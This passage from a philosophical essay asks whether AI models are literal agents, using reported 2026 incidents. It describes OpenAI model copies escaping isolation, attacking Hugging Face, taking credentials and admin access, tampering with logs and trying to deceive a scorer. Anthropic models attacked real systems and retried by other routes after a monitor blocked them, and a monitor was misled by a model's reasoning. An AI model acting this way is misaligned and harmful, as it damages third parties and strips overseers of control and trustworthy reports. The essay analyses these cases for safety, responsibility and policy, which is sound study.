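- Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one considers, as Kenton and colleagues recognised.
- Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving it. One therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
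- A network with fixed weights always applies the same rule, yet its output changes with its input. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes one counts.

They call a set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work. The conclusion fits language models well. The weights alone are a file that stays the same from one conversation to the next, but if we draw the boundary to include the memory, the system can learn from its mistakes.

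Agency can be relative to a frame and still be real. A train's speed is also relative to a frame, but there is a fact about how fast the train is moving relative to the ground. On this view, the question of whether a network or a hare is literally an agent is incomplete until someone specifies the frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, which would bring literal agency very close to Dennett's stance.

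Theorists of autonomy give good reason to think that an agent's boundary doesn't depend on the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to set its own boundary, as a cell does with its membrane, so an observer who draws the line elsewhere is wrong about the cell. An observer has no comparable way to determine whether a language model's notes are part of the model, and the developers can move the notes to another computer or give them to a different model.

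## What follows if neural networks are, or are not, literally agents

People who build, test and regulate AI systems have to make decisions about them before philosophers agree on what an agent is. Some of these decisions became urgent in 2026, when AI models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines one such incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 running copies of OpenAI's models, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained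 access to real systems. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them.

### Will an apparent goal last?

Suppose a coding system always backs up a user's files before it changes them. It may have an inner goal, meaning a state that represents the files as safe and makes the system choose whatever actions will keep them safe. It may have only habits, such as running the backup command whenever it is about to edit. Or it may be playing a role, doing what a careful engineer would do. All three lead to the same behaviour in ordinary use, so even if the system's record is perfect, researchers have to change the conditions to find out what it would do in ones that nobody has tested.

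| Change | Inner goal | Habits | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual backup command stops working | Finds another way to protect the files | Repeats the command or edits anyway | Finds another way, as a careful engineer would |
| The backup command would damage the files | Does not run it | Runs it | Does not run it |
| The instructions describe the system as a reckless engineer | Still protects the files | Depends on what sets off the habit | May stop protecting them |

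These are pure cases, and real systems seem to be mixtures. GPT-OSS-20B seemed to act from habit when it picked up a useless key, and models seemed to be role-playing when their preferences changed with the kind of text they were writing. A rich enough set of habits could also include looking for alternatives, so evidence from inside the system would help. If researchers could find the state that represents the files as safe, and predictably change the system's behaviour by altering that state, they would have better grounds for expecting the goal to last.

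Anthropic's follow-up tests show how hard this is in practice. The company simulated the situation in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 had caused harm. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only when their written reasoning correctly described the surroundings as fake. A model with a lasting goal of avoiding real harm might behave like this, but so might one with a habit of calling its surroundings fake whenever a task gets difficult. The two would behave differently in a real system, but testing them there could harm someone.

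Prediction therefore depends on how a system works inside. If wanting something consists in having the right inner states, as Fodor thought, then prediction depends on whether the system is literally an agent. If an agent must maintain itself, as Jaeger requires, then prediction doesn't depend on literal agency, because we can't infer whether a network will keep backing up files from its inability to make its own chips. An instrumentalist can treat the goal as a useful fiction, but then has less reason to rely on it for predictions in conditions unlike those already tested.

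### From goals to resources and resistance

A well-known argument in AI safety concludes that a capable system with almost any goal could become dangerous:

1. The system pursues a goal and looks for new means when the old ones fail.
2. It is good at working out which means would help.
3. Money, computing power and access to other systems would help with almost any goal. Being switched off or given a different goal would usually get in the way.
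4. The system will therefore tend to acquire resources and to resist being switched off or corrected, unless its goal includes something that counts against this.

It matters which sense of agency the first premise uses. A thermostat pursues a temperature by Nagel's criteria, but it does not resist when someone turns the dial, because it cannot represent that as a threat to its old setting. The conclusion follows only if a system chooses actions by their expected effects and has a goal that extends to what happens after someone changes or stops it. A system that takes its goal from its instructions might gather resources during a task but have no reason to prevent people from giving it new instructions.

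In the argument, survival is only a means to the system's goal, whatever that goal is, so the system need not maintain itself as an organism does. Someone who agrees with Jaeger that a network is not an agent could still expect it to resist being switched off.

Dangerous behaviour may also not require a literal agent. A computer worm copies itself between machines and can be hard to remove, though few people would say that it wants to spread. A language model might resist being switched off because it is imitating stories in which machines resist it, or because training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles. The harm to people could be the same in every case.

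That is right about the harm, but preventing it also requires knowing how the system will respond to being stopped. An ordinary computer worm uses only the methods its author gave it, while a more flexible system may find a way around a barrier. In a small number of experiments, Anthropic studied how its models responded after an automatic monitor blocked a harmful action. Mythos 5 often tried something similar by another route, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. Engineers can measure this difference without deciding whether either model is literally an agent.

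The 2026 incidents support the claim about resources better than the claim about resistance. The OpenAI models' only task was to pass a hacking test, but in trying to do so they obtained other people's login details, wider internet access and administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. Some also tampered with records of their own actions. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the models' written reasoning was about deceiving an automated scorer, not people. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents, and one early Claude model tried eight times to give up its task.

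Some of the OpenAI models risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is compatible with the argument, since survival is worth protecting only while it serves the goal, but it suggests that "pass the test" was not the whole goal. The worker bee's sting raised a similar puzzle, which inclusive fitness helps to solve. The models have no such evolutionary history, but they were trained, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the causes of the behaviour in training.

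### Motives

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They base this on what the models wrote and did. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the models had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not using such a check.

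The mistake is evidence that something represented the check to the models, even if it was only the text they had read and the notes they exchanged about it. The check did not exist, so it could not have sent them any signals, just as the Holy Grail cannot guide a knight. A purely mechanistic account would trace how that text changed the models' calculations and made some actions more likely than others. It could be complete without mentioning motives, but it would have to include whatever carried the mistaken information.

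One could test the motive by telling the same model that only the answer counted and seeing whether it just submitted the answer. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and said that even its own researchers could not use it. They also had to rely on other AI models to read most of about 1,300 very long records. These readers often adopted the point of view of the model they were reading about, which could make its behaviour look more purposeful than it was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

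### Recklessness

Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning" for interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. In July 2026 the company reported that its models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on what the model said.

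Its evidence of bias comes from comparing judgements. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same material piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, which included a statement that there was no internet access and so gave the original copy some reason to think that apparently real websites were fake.

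The evidence of recklessness is stronger. Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that its surroundings were real. The model wrote that they might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the internet was real made it abandon that route. Most people would call a person reckless for carrying on like this after admitting that the danger might be real.

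The mechanistic explanation is that a language model continues the text in front of it, so a long record of attacks makes another attack likely. Many of the model's training exercises were also simulations, which may have left it inclined to call any doubtful situation simulated. One of Anthropic's experiments fits this account well. A reminder of which systems the task covered, given immediately before Mythos 5's next step, made the model stop at once in 90 per cent of replays. The figure fell to 40 per cent when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". People also find it easier to break a rule some time after hearing it, but a commitment that weakens this much within three steps is a poor example of a lasting goal.

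A simple version of that explanation, on which the model just continues what it was doing, does not fit Opus 4.7. This model recognised that it was attacking a real company but took the company to be part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against the company's system, from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The short explanation "it thinks it has permission" predicts this pattern. A full mechanistic account would also predict it, but no such account exists yet.

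The words "motive" and "reckless" are therefore justified as descriptions of what the models do when circumstances change, but this does not show that the models are intentional agents. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak signs of them. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

Taking a model's stated beliefs at face value can weaken monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself based on a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it treated as true the claim, in the reasoning it read, that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half of them. Investigators can ask about motives without making this mistake if they also ask about mechanisms. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish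 both what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

### Who is responsible?

In an October 2026 address, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). AFPBB News reports that he wanted developers of AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what these systems do.

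The Pope was speaking about legal status, but merely calling machines agents could have a similar effect. "The models broke in" leaves out the people who mistakenly connected a test to the internet or set tasks that turned out to be impossible. It also leaves out decisions about training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

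Avoiding the language of agency can also hide human responsibility. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which drew attention to the faulty set-up. It looked for causes in how it had trained the models only when it treated their own conduct as a further problem.

Even if the models were literally agents, they would not necessarily be to blame. Potter points out that people blame someone who steals bread for fun more than someone who steals it to feed a family, because the hungry thief seems to have less control over the situation. Both agency in this sense and blame come in degrees. But blame also requires being able to understand why an action is wrong and to answer for it. Nobody blames a hare for eating a farmer's crops, even if its goals are real. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had authorised its attack, the model conceded every time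 that it had gone too far. But it had not raised the question itself, and it could not compensate anyone.

A second agent does not always reduce the responsibility of the first. An employer can be liable for what an employee does, and an owner for what a dog does. Wong describes a view on which machines act autonomously but on behalf of people and institutions, and notes that on this view they still act. One could therefore accept that AI systems are agents and still agree with the Pope about who should answer for them. Lawmakers also don't have to wait for philosophers to settle whether AI systems are agents. Companies are legal persons, and lawmakers did not first have to settle whether a company literally wants anything.

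### Can an AI system have interests?

A system can have moral status, meaning that others owe it something, without having responsibilities to them, as a newborn baby does. People could therefore protect AI systems from mistreatment, if they turned out to need it, without treating them as responsible for their actions. Whether AI systems could need this protection depends on whether anything can be good or bad for them.

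If interests require self-maintenance of the kind that theorists of autonomy describe, today's language models have no interests, and making them more intelligent would not change that. But bacteria would have interests on this view. Most people see nothing wrong with killing bacteria with soap, so the view's defenders also need to explain why some interests matter morally and others do not.

A common view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, agency is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status. A person who was completely paralysed and could no longer plan could still suffer, while a chess program could pursue victory without feeling anything. To know whether a language model had moral status, we would need to know whether it felt anything, and its statements about its feelings are no better evidence than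 its statements about its wants.

Literal agency matters most if moral status depends on having preferences that others can satisfy or frustrate. It would be odd to owe something to a thermostat just because it is convenient to say it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, so the preferences presumably have to be real. A mild realist like Dennett might say preferences are real to the extent that they form a reliable pattern, which would make moral status a matter of degree. With language models, it is also unclear what has the preferences. If they belong to a character and not to the weights, ending a conversation might frustrate them, or the same character might pursue them again in the next conversation.
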